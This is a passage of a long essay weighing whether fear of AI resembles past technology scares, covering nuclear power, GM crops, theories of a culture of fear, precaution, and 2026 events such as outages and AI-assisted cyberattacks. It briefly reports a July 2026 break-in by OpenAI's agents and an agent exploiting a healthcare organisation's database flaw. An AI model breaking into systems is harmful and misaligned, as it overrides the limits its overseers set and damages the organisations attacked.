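Counting deaths also leaves out much of what people feared. Nearly 5,000 young people had cancer because of Chernobyl, and most of them survived but needed treatment. Japan's Ministry of the Environment notes that UNSCEAR's report on Fukushima does not address distress, stigma or the loss of homes and livelihoods. A comparison of deaths per terawatt-hour counts none of this, nor does it count the restrictions that Welsh and Cumbrian farmers lived with for up to 26 years.

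The average also leaves out the risk from war. Gale, who supports nuclear power, thinks that safer designs have dealt with most of the risk of accidents and that the greatest dangers are attacks on reactors and the use of civilian reactors to make material for weapons. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia power station in Ukraine and turned it into a military camp, and a Russian drone damaged the structure covering the ruined reactor at Chernobyl. In 2026 there were attacks near nuclear power stations in Iran and the United Arab Emirates. None of these attacks caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so they hardly affect the average.

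On this evidence, fear of nuclear power was justified when it made reactors safer, but excessive when it led Germany to close working reactors before its coal plants. Some people mainly feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and the accident record gives them no reason to worry less.

### Genetically modified crops

To make a GM crop, scientists alter a plant's DNA directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Most commercial GM crops produce a protein that kills insect pests, tolerate a weedkiller, or do both. American farmers adopted them quickly from 1996. In Europe, governments approved no new ones between late 1998 and 2004, a pause known as the de facto moratorium, and in 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. Approvals for imports resumed, but European farmers still grow hardly any GM crops apart from one insect-resistant maize, mostly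 in Spain. Burgess traces the campaign against "Frankenfoods" to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides that popularised a sharp distinction between the natural and the artificial.

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compared long-term disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten food from GM crops for twenty years, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten much less. It found no pattern of differences in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, allergies or autism that it could link to the food. Based on this comparison, animal studies and chemical tests, the committee concluded that there was no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe than conventional ones. National trends could hide a small effect, but they are good evidence that the food was not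 causing an epidemic.

The committee was less reassuring about farming. Where farmers relied heavily on a single weedkiller, weeds had evolved resistance to it, which the committee called a major agricultural problem. It also found no sign that American yields had risen faster since farmers adopted genetically modified crops.

That last finding seems to contradict a well-known 2014 meta-analysis, in which the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average increased yields by 22 per cent and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent. But they averaged over many countries, and the gains were larger in poor countries and for insect-resistant crops. A farmer in India who could not control bollworms had more to gain from an insect-resistant plant than a farmer in Iowa who already sprayed effectively. The 22 per cent average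 is therefore of little use for estimating what Europe lost by not growing the crops.

The gravest accusation against opponents of genetically modified crops concerns Golden Rice. Scientists announced the rice in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries, and supporters accuse Greenpeace and other campaigners of prolonging that suffering by opposing the rice. Opponents reply that supplements and a varied diet already work, and that the rice is an advertisement for an industry whose other products do little for the poor.

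The accusation that opponents of genetically modified crops delayed golden rice is partly fair. Campaigners lobbied against the rice for two decades, and protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013. But there were also technical delays. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use, an improved one followed only in 2005, and breeders then needed years to put the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. The Philippines approved cultivation in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024, ruling that the safety of the rice was still in dispute. Opponents are responsible for at most some of the delay, and nobody can say exactly how much.

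Newer techniques, such as gene editing, can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU's existing GM law covered such plants. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt most edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. More extensively altered plants would stay under the existing law. This approach would regulate plants according to what has changed in them, which makes more sense than treating the use of a laboratory technique as the hazard.

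Fear that GM food would make people ill was an overreaction, at least after the first decade of evidence, but concern about resistant weeds was not. Some Europeans objected mainly to corporate control of seed, or to interfering with nature, as in the editorials that Howarth studied, and evidence about health cannot refute either objection.

### How common are false alarms?

Critics of regulation have compiled long lists of alleged false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 of them for *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2013 volume from the European Environment Agency, looking for cases in which a government had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. They found four: an American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to a maize disease.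 In many of the other cases, the danger was real, was still in dispute, or had never led to regulation.

This undermines the lists, but it doesn't show that only 5 per cent of alarms are false. Hansen and Tickner did not count a scare as a false alarm if scientists were still arguing about it or if it had not led to a regulation. Their definition also concerns whether a hazard exists, while the usual complaint about nuclear power is that people exaggerated a real hazard. The title of another chapter in the volume, Dorfman, Fucic and Thomas's *Late lessons from Chernobyl, early warnings from Fukushima*, suggests the agency's own view of nuclear accidents.

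Asbestos shows the harm that underreaction can do. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers. Parliament's first regulations came into force in the early 1930s and covered only part of the industry, and Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused almost entirely by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, so it still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain. For much of the twentieth century, someone who judged the danger by the deaths so far would have thought the inspectors alarmist.

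### What the cases say about AI

Nuclear power and GM crops come up in debates about AI because they are known for having frightened people more than the evidence warranted, while asbestos is known for having frightened people too little. To find out how often alarms about new technologies are justified, a researcher would have to list the alarms before anyone knew the outcomes and then follow every one. Hansen and Tickner drew their 88 cases from scares that somebody had already dismissed, so those cases can't be used to estimate how often alarms are justified. A successful precaution is also easy to mistake for a false alarm. If governments had acted on asbestos in 1898, few people today would have heard of mesothelioma, and a critic might well have counted asbestos as a false alarm.

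Even a reliable base rate would need adjusting for who gave the warning. By the time of the National Academies review, the major scientific bodies were broadly reassuring about GM food, and most of the alarm came from campaigners. With AI, some of the most prominent warnings come from people who helped develop it. These people may be wrong, but campaigners' failed predictions about maize are poor evidence of that.

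Past accidents can also be a bad guide to how large a future accident might be. Hydropower has caused about 176,000 deaths since 1965, about 171,000 of them from the failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975. Without Banqiao, dams would look as safe as wind turbines, at 0.04 deaths per TWh instead of 1.3. An estimate based on a record without such a failure would have been more than thirty times too low.

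For AI, the record is very short. Suppose a type of AI system has the same chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and three years pass without one. Even if the yearly chance were 63 per cent, three quiet years would still occur about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard we could not rule out a chance that high. After ten quiet years, the highest chance we could not rule out would be 26 per cent. This does not make such a high risk likely, but we can learn little from the absence of a catastrophe so far, and even less if each year's systems are more capable than the last.

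Experts who understand how a technology works can put a limit on the harm it could do, even when past accidents don't show one. Engineers know what a reactor core contains and how fallout spreads, so they can calculate roughly what would happen if most of it escaped. A GM maize plant with one added protein is still maize, and toxicologists can test the protein. Researchers have no comparable calculation for an AI system more capable than any that exists. The nuclear industry could also learn from its accidents. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, people rewrote the rules for the next generation of reactors, which would not be possible after an accident that left no survivors.

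It is still useful, as with nuclear power, to ask what would replace the thing a precaution stops. Germany's closures look bad mainly because coal replaced the lost nuclear power. If a government halted work on larger AI models, people would still have the present ones, but they might turn to a laboratory in another country with weaker safeguards, or lose medical discoveries that the larger models would have made possible. Nobody has figures for these alternatives nearly as good as those for coal and nuclear power, so a calculation like the one for 100 TWh is not yet possible.

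Burgess's point about victims may also apply to AI. A student convinced that AI will soon kill everyone may stop studying or saving, and would be worse off for it if the forecast was wrong. People warning about AI could reduce that harm without softening their estimates, by giving the chance of survival along with the chance of disaster and by telling people what they can do.

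## Is a culture of fear producing the concern about AI?

Burgess traced fear of radiation to a story people told about nuclear power. Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, looks for a cause common to all scares. In *Culture of Fear* (2002, first published in 1997), he argued that people in Western societies live longer and more safely than their ancestors did, yet have become generally anxious. If he is right, AI is only the latest object of this anxiety, and the software itself would explain little of the alarm.

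### Fear without a fixed object

Furedi starts from the gap between what people fear and what harms them. After the Paddington rail crash, thousands of London commuters switched to driving, which was more dangerous. When the Channel Tunnel was completed, the British media warned of a major accident, then of terrorist bombs, then of rabid animals arriving from France, although nobody had learned anything new about rabies. In Furedi's view, the tunnel gave people a specific object for worries they already had. He calls this state of mind a "free-floating consciousness" of risk, which moves from one object to another.

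He then argues that people have come to see themselves as vulnerable. Taking a risk is a choice that may bring some gain, whereas being "at risk" is a condition that experts diagnose from a profile, and the sensible course is to avoid danger altogether. British newspapers used the phrase "at risk" 2,037 times in 1994 and 18,003 times in 2000. These are raw totals from a news database, so part of the rise may be due to the database adding more newspapers.

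Furedi finally extended the argument to policy in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009). He argued that officials had begun to ask what could possibly go wrong instead of what was likely to, and that they planned for the worst because almost anything could go wrong. This reasoning can make people reckless as well as timid. Furedi found it among environmental campaigners and also in the American case for invading Iraq, when President Bush said that the country could not wait for final proof.

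Furedi's main example from computing is the millennium bug. Many programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. A Wall Street economist warned of famine in the United States, Lloyd's of London would not insure ships without a certificate, and organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem. Very little happened, and Furedi treats this as proof of a delusion, but programmers had repaired a lot of faulty code by then. Still, countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, so some of the money was probably wasted.

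Furedi finds the same structure in fears about other people. The self-help book *Toxic Parents* compared bad parenting to a chemical that spreads through a child's body. Ungar had put fear of child abductors and fear of chemicals in different categories, which is inconsistent with Furedi's argument. Furedi also thinks that Giddens's idea of manufactured risk describes what people worry about without explaining why they came to distrust human invention. But using the word "toxic" for both parents and chemicals is weak evidence that the two fears share a cause. The word is a metaphor when applied to parents, and people may still fear chemicals because some of them are poisonous.

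His record on particular scares is mixed. He was right that the MMR vaccine did not cause autism. But he dismissed the link between long flights and blood clots as speculation, and in 2007 research for the World Health Organization found that flights of four hours or more roughly double the risk, though it remains small. He also doubted warnings that sunbathing causes skin cancer, which it does. Believing that society is too fearful doesn't help anyone work out which fears are justified.

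### Precaution and a medical model

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises worst-case policy more precisely in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, but rejects the strong version, which requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group including scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is an example of the strong version and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein argues that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A regulator who holds back a new drug until tests are complete protects patients from its side effects, but also lets some die whom the drug would have saved.

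Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve an AI model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the model works, it will save 400 lives a year. If it fails, it will falsely reassure doctors and cause 300 deaths a year. The regulator can wait two years for a full trial, approve the model everywhere now, or try it in a tenth of hospitals for six months and then extend or withdraw it. The table gives lives saved over the two years, compared with waiting, and assumes that six months is enough to show whether the model works.

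| Decision | If the model works | If it fails | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait two years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve everywhere now | +800 | −600 | +100 |
| Try in a tenth of hospitals first | +620 | −15 | about +300 |

Strong precaution rules out all three options, because approving the model everywhere may kill 600 people, waiting may kill 800, and even the small trial might kill 15. To choose, the regulator needs to know how likely the model is to work. Approving it everywhere is better than waiting if that chance is above 43 per cent, but better than the small trial only if it is above about 76 per cent.

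An AI tool has already failed in hospitals. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis tool from the software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

Sunstein thinks people overlook the harm of waiting partly because they mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. They also tend to picture a bad outcome and forget to ask how likely it is. His remedy is to look at the risks on all sides, but someone has to supply the figures. In the sepsis example, the estimate of 400 lives might well come from the company selling the model. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on his later book *Laws of Fear*, accepts much of his criticism of the principle but finds his own proposals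 deficient, including those on cost-benefit analysis.

The small trial is close to what Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, recommended in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared two strategies, anticipation and resilience. With anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers. With resilience, people try things, make mistakes and learn how to recover in better shape. He thought resilience usually worked better, since nobody can predict most dangers and a society that forbids mistakes stops learning from them. He also held that wealth protects health because richer people can afford better food and doctors, so a costly safety rule can kill more people than it saves. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, repeats this point with approval in *Risks in the Modern World*.

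Wildavsky shared some of Furedi's diagnosis. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote just after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, he argued that risk was unlikely to have risen so fast in so many parts of life at once. He suggested that the explanation lay less in "what is out there" than in "what is in us".

### The argument applied to AI

Norman Lewis made a similar argument about AI in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, published in the online magazine *Spiked* in June 2023. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and others had just signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lewis wrote that this fear had little to do with the technology. He attributed it to an elite that saw machines as agents and people as passive objects, and that had forgotten how far people decide what becomes of an invention. He contrasted this mood with Vasily Grossman's novel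 *Life and Fate*, written after the Second World War, which imagines a machine that can compose melodies and feel pity for a sick puppy.

Lewis's history is selective. He also mentions the play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots wipe out humanity, the film *Metropolis* (1927) and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, but he calls them exceptions to a more hopeful rule and offers only one novel as evidence for that rule. Later events have also undermined his view of the technology. He mocked the idea that AI systems were close to acting independently, three years before the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

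Other writers have proposed different moods. Harkness (2023) points to a cultural taste for Armageddon, which spares people the work of weighing competing values. Malik (2024), in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, writes that H. G. Wells did not trust the common man, so he had a benign dictatorship end the atomic war he imagined before the First World War. Malik sees something similar in the awe and fear that now surround AI. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies blames a loss of faith in institutions after the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and failed wars in the Middle East. He calls the alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

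One item in that series counts against the argument. James Lewis cites a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure includes only the deaths that governments reported, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have overestimated the toll, but a pandemic did begin within a year of the forecast.

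The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* comes closest to the idea of free-floating fear when it remarks that the new prophets of doom appeared just as climate alarm lost its audience. If the public had simply moved its fear from climate change to AI, concern about AI should be concentrated among people who used to worry about the climate. But the Pew surveys found that Republicans in the United States are about as concerned about AI as Democrats are, though far fewer Republicans call climate change a major threat. The columnist was writing mainly about academics, politicians and founders of technology companies, however, and some of them may have moved from climate change to AI.

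These writers also worry about the regulation that fear of AI may produce. Norman Lewis thought that the rush to regulate reinforced the belief that there was something to be afraid of. James Lewis warned that lawmakers might turn needless principles for responsible AI into laws that would hold back the economy and hurt poorer people most. According to New Humanist, the investor Peter Thiel, who has money in several AI companies, was among the first to say that overregulating AI out of fear could do more harm than good.

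The sepsis example shows how such harm could happen. To show that it had happened, a critic would need to name a rule, measure the harm it did, and show that talk of extinction led to the rule. The last step is doubtful, because in Kayser-Bril's account of European politics, talk of existential risk came before efforts to weaken a law on AI.

### Why this technology, and why now

A general culture of fear is a poor explanation for fear of AI in particular. By Furedi's count, the language of risk was already everywhere in 2000, when hardly anyone outside the field was afraid of AI. Furedi also mentions that the philosopher John Leslie, in a 1996 book on human extinction, listed disasters involving computers among the dangers that people often failed to recognise. The public took little notice for another quarter of a century, and the obvious change since then is that AI has become more capable.

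Furedi could answer that the mood makes people ready to react, and that some event determines what they react to. That is reasonable, but the explanation must then account for the event too, which means considering AI itself. The public also distinguishes between uses of AI more than we would expect if its fear were free-floating. Eriksson and colleagues found that Americans strongly rejected robot surgery without a doctor present but were fairly relaxed about emotional support from AI in a personal crisis.

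The theory has more trouble explaining why people who build AI fear it. Furedi describes anxious citizens who distrust invention and avoid risk, but Altman and Hassabis have spent years inventing something they say could end in extinction. Norman Lewis answers that they share their class's low opinion of humanity. Malik suggests that frightening talk helps them evade scrutiny. Neither answer fits Geoffrey Hinton very well. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 saying that AI was gaining human-like abilities sooner than experts had forecast, a claim other people can check whatever he thinks of humanity.

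Critics can also easily use mood to explain why other people are less worried about AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens says that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She may be right about its readers, but the essay could still be correct. She seems to know this, because she goes on to dispute its claims.

Furedi's complaint that people have given up on probability does not fit this debate either, because people who warn about AI, such as Dario Amodei, often quote probabilities. A better complaint would be that many of these numbers are guesses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to make them more rigorous. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to make them price the most severe AI risks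 too. An insurer who starts from "what if" still has to produce a figure that other people can challenge.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Doctors can learn by trial and error from a bad sepsis model, which the regulator can withdraw after six months, but nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone.

Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a world in which the slightest error might spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, and wrote that people there would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. They would disagree with someone who fears advanced AI about whether we live in that world. Most hazards call for both preventing harm and recovering from it. Lodge (2009) notes that governments facing natural disasters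 have to decide both how much to spend on defences and how to deal with the aftermath.

Sunstein put a similar limit on his own argument. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Suppose a company can publish a new model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run it, either now or after a year of testing, and can't take them back afterwards. Publishing them would bring users £100 million a year in benefits for ten years, with a 5 per cent chance that criminals could use the model to do £10 billion of damage. The expected damage is £500 million, half the total benefit, so publishing is worthwhile on average. But if a year's testing has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the danger when it exists, waiting avoids £200 million of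 expected damage and costs about £120 million in lost benefits. If the chance is only 10 per cent, waiting costs about twice what it avoids, so a delay like this is worthwhile only if people use it to learn enough about the danger.

When nobody can put even a rough probability on the worst case, one rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would favour delaying a system that might cause extinction, because far fewer people would die waiting for its discoveries than would die in an extinction. But Sunstein's earlier objection can apply here too. If someone replies that only advanced AI could save humanity from some other catastrophe, the worst outcomes are equal and maximin gives no answer. People then have to judge which scenario is more plausible, which again requires something like estimating probabilities.

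### Is it a false choice?

*Culture of Fear or Risk Society?* (2018), a paper for a sociology conference in Toronto, argues that researchers on risk have split unnecessarily into two camps, one studying global dangers that industry produces and the other studying excessive fear and the damage it does. The paper holds that both camps are partly right, and uses Giddens to connect them. Modern capitalism produces harmful side effects worldwide, as Beck said, but it also speeds up people's lives and leaves them more on their own. They depend less on people they know and more on distant systems they cannot inspect, which Giddens thought a less satisfying form of trust. He called the result ontological insecurity, a loss of confidence that the world and one's place in it will remain stable.

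A woman who moves to a new city for work might hardly know her neighbours. Her bank might answer her questions with a chatbot and use software she has never seen to decide whether she gets a loan. She may be more afraid of AI than the facts warrant because she feels alone and powerless, but the software may also be faulty. A sociologist could explain her fear without testing the software. Even if an engineer fixed it, she might not feel much better.

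This seems right, and it improves on Furedi, who tends to treat a social explanation of a fear as a reason to discount the fear. It leaves open how much of the concern about a hazard comes from insecurity and how much from the hazard itself. Temperature records give a fairly good idea of the second part for climate change, but people disagree about how large the hazard from advanced AI is.

### Resilience for a transformative technology

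Someone can reject the apocalyptic mood and still expect AI to change society profoundly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, STABL. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives are high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing the technology down, are in the same corner. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and find that few others do.

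Norman Lewis also accused the doomsayers of technological determinism and thought they massively overestimated AI. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests of whether it can automate AI research. They reported that expert reviewers had rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Their case for calm is based on how slowly organisations change, which researchers can study, and does not require a theory about anyone's state of mind.

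Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An optimist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but they think the sceptic should also ask whether people can make drug testing faster, for example by doing some of it in computer simulations. Faster testing would shorten the drug lag Sunstein describes without anyone having to accept untested medicines.

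They want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks and call it the most neglected defence today. A hospital, for example, might train its nurses to spot sepsis when the software is down. The neglect may be ending, since the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* But that commitment does not by itself provide working backups. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warned in December that American operators of critical infrastructure were adopting AI faster than anyone could guard against the risks.

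Resilience as Wildavsky meant it is a poor defence against a system that could defeat every attempt at recovery. Kapoor and colleagues also keep alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one defence among several. How well resilience would work depends on whether the obstacles they describe would also slow down an AI system trying to get round them. A hospital committee that can delay a software purchase for a year cannot delay an agent that has already broken into the hospital's network.

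## Do scares about present-day AI look more like panics than fears of catastrophe do?

One might expect scares about present-day AI to resemble moral panics more than fear of catastrophe does, because most of the panics that sociologists have studied were about things already happening, such as fights at seaside resorts. Agents that break into computer networks already exist, whereas human extinction is a forecast. Critics of talk about extinction, however, tend to treat worry about present harms as more sober. A fair comparison needs the same information about each: what set it off, whom people blamed, what they predicted, what anyone later measured and how fast attention fell.

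### Deepfakes and cheating

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video that software has made to look or sound like a real person. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a fake President Biden told them to save their vote for November. The World Economic Forum had just published a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. With elections due in dozens of countries, commentators predicted that fakes would deceive voters on a large scale and might decide a close election.

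Investigators traced the call to Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals. He said he had wanted to alert people to the danger. If so, he was a moral entrepreneur who created his own example of the threat. Other people blamed Russia, social media platforms or AI developers, and they didn't focus on any one culprit for long.

Kapoor and Narayanan later examined 78 deepfakes from that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around the main elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and a count of detected fakes misses the ones nobody noticed. It also misses people who dismissed real evidence as fake, as Donald Trump did when he claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris. Still,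 nothing on the predicted scale came to light. *Time* ran an article headed "AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections" six days before the American vote, which was the last date attached to the prediction.

The alarm over cheating lasted much longer. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and within a week *The Atlantic* had declared the college essay dead. New York City's schools blocked the chatbot in January 2023 and lifted the ban in May. Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford University surveyed American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. Before it, 60 to 70 per cent of pupils admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month. The share was about the same or slightly lower in 2023, so at first ChatGPT may have changed how pupils cheated more than how many did.

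Nobody knows how far that remained true as the tools spread. *The Guardian* found that British universities confirmed about 5 cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. But when researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written exam answers under invented names, markers missed 94 per cent of them, so the number of confirmed cases is a poor guide to the total.

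People mostly blamed the students, who are close to the soft target that Cohen thought a panic needed. Some of them had done nothing wrong. Stanford researchers tested seven programs that claim to detect AI writing on 91 essays by people learning English, and on average the programs labelled 61 per cent of the essays as machine-made. Unlike the Mods and Rockers, cheating students did not fade from view, because teachers have more essays to mark every term.

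### Chatbot companions

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over their son's death. Each case had an identifiable victim and a company to hold responsible. Campaigners warned that companion chatbots would leave many more young people isolated, dependent or suicidal. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

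Researchers have measured people's exposure to chatbots far better than any resulting harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Many people in distress therefore talk to the chatbot, but the estimate doesn't measure whether it helps them or makes them worse. In 2023, 20 per cent of American high school students told a government survey that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product that most teenagers use will have many suicidal users. In a four-week trial of 981 adults that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users were also the loneliest, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

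The scare over AI companions shows more of the hostility typical of a moral panic than the scare over deepfakes did. It is not yet known whether the reaction is out of proportion to the harm. Some people would object to companions on moral grounds whatever research found about harm. Attention has not collapsed, partly because lawsuits take years and each new filing makes news.

### The outages of November 2026

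In mid-November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose failure grounded aircraft for hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade, according to an earlier version of the story.

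AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, explains that AI agents are finding flaws in widely used software and that companies are rushing to patch them. A hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to patching of this kind. Barmann expects many more such failures in the coming months.

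According to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), the disruptions set off a spree of panic buying. This was panic in the everyday sense, which does not require an enemy. A man who makes political videos told the Associated Press that the outages made people feel helpless and realise how much of their lives they had handed over to systems they did not understand. Others spread conspiracy theories that named a culprit, although investigators had not found one. None of these stories produced an enemy that most people accepted. By 5 December it was too early to say how quickly attention would fall.

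### When harm followed the alarm

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence in months rather than years. Three months later, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Judged that week, the warning would have shown two of the usual signs of a panic, a large reaction and little harm.

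On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that, at that point, experts had not seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as the flaws were being found. Three weeks later the centre's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which means the rise had begun before the experts could see it.

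The NCSC gave no total, but Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts the breaches that businesses report to it. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access") contains these figures, which are used to calculate the daily rates.

| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
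|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

For comparison, businesses reported 1,256 incidents in the whole previous financial year, or 3.4 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The jump in October probably overstates the increase in attacks. When a contractor handles a company's data, both may report the same breach, so one attack on a large contractor can generate many reports. The figures also cover every kind of unauthorised access, whether or not the attacker used AI.

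Firms that help hacked companies recover saw a similar but smaller rise. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which estimated that breaches rose by 30 to 100 per cent in October. On 29 October, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. These firms profit from alarm, but not all of them reported a surge. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as a year earlier, and Rapid7 had 41 per cent more but no increase in severe ones.

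Blame went partly to criminals whom few people could name, but governments also pointed to the technology. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions. The NCSC put more weight on neglected maintenance. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), it said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The change was in the speed of attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attacker who gave an agent rudimentary instructions to get into an Argentine healthcare organisation. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw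 in the way a website passed requests to its database.

The June warning was right about the direction of change and roughly right about its timing, but nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to AI.

### The same questions about catastrophe

The fear of catastrophe grew after the release of ChatGPT, the May 2023 statement on extinction and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, with no single event setting it off. People have come to blame a handful of companies, as in the San Francisco lawsuit. Nobody can yet check the main prediction, that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control from humans, although some forecasts give dates for steps towards it.

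Warnings of existential risk have affected the public less than one would expect of a panic. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about this risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and do not see how the message relates to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The lawsuit came a year later, but four organisations brought it, so it is weak evidence of wider mobilisation.

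### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

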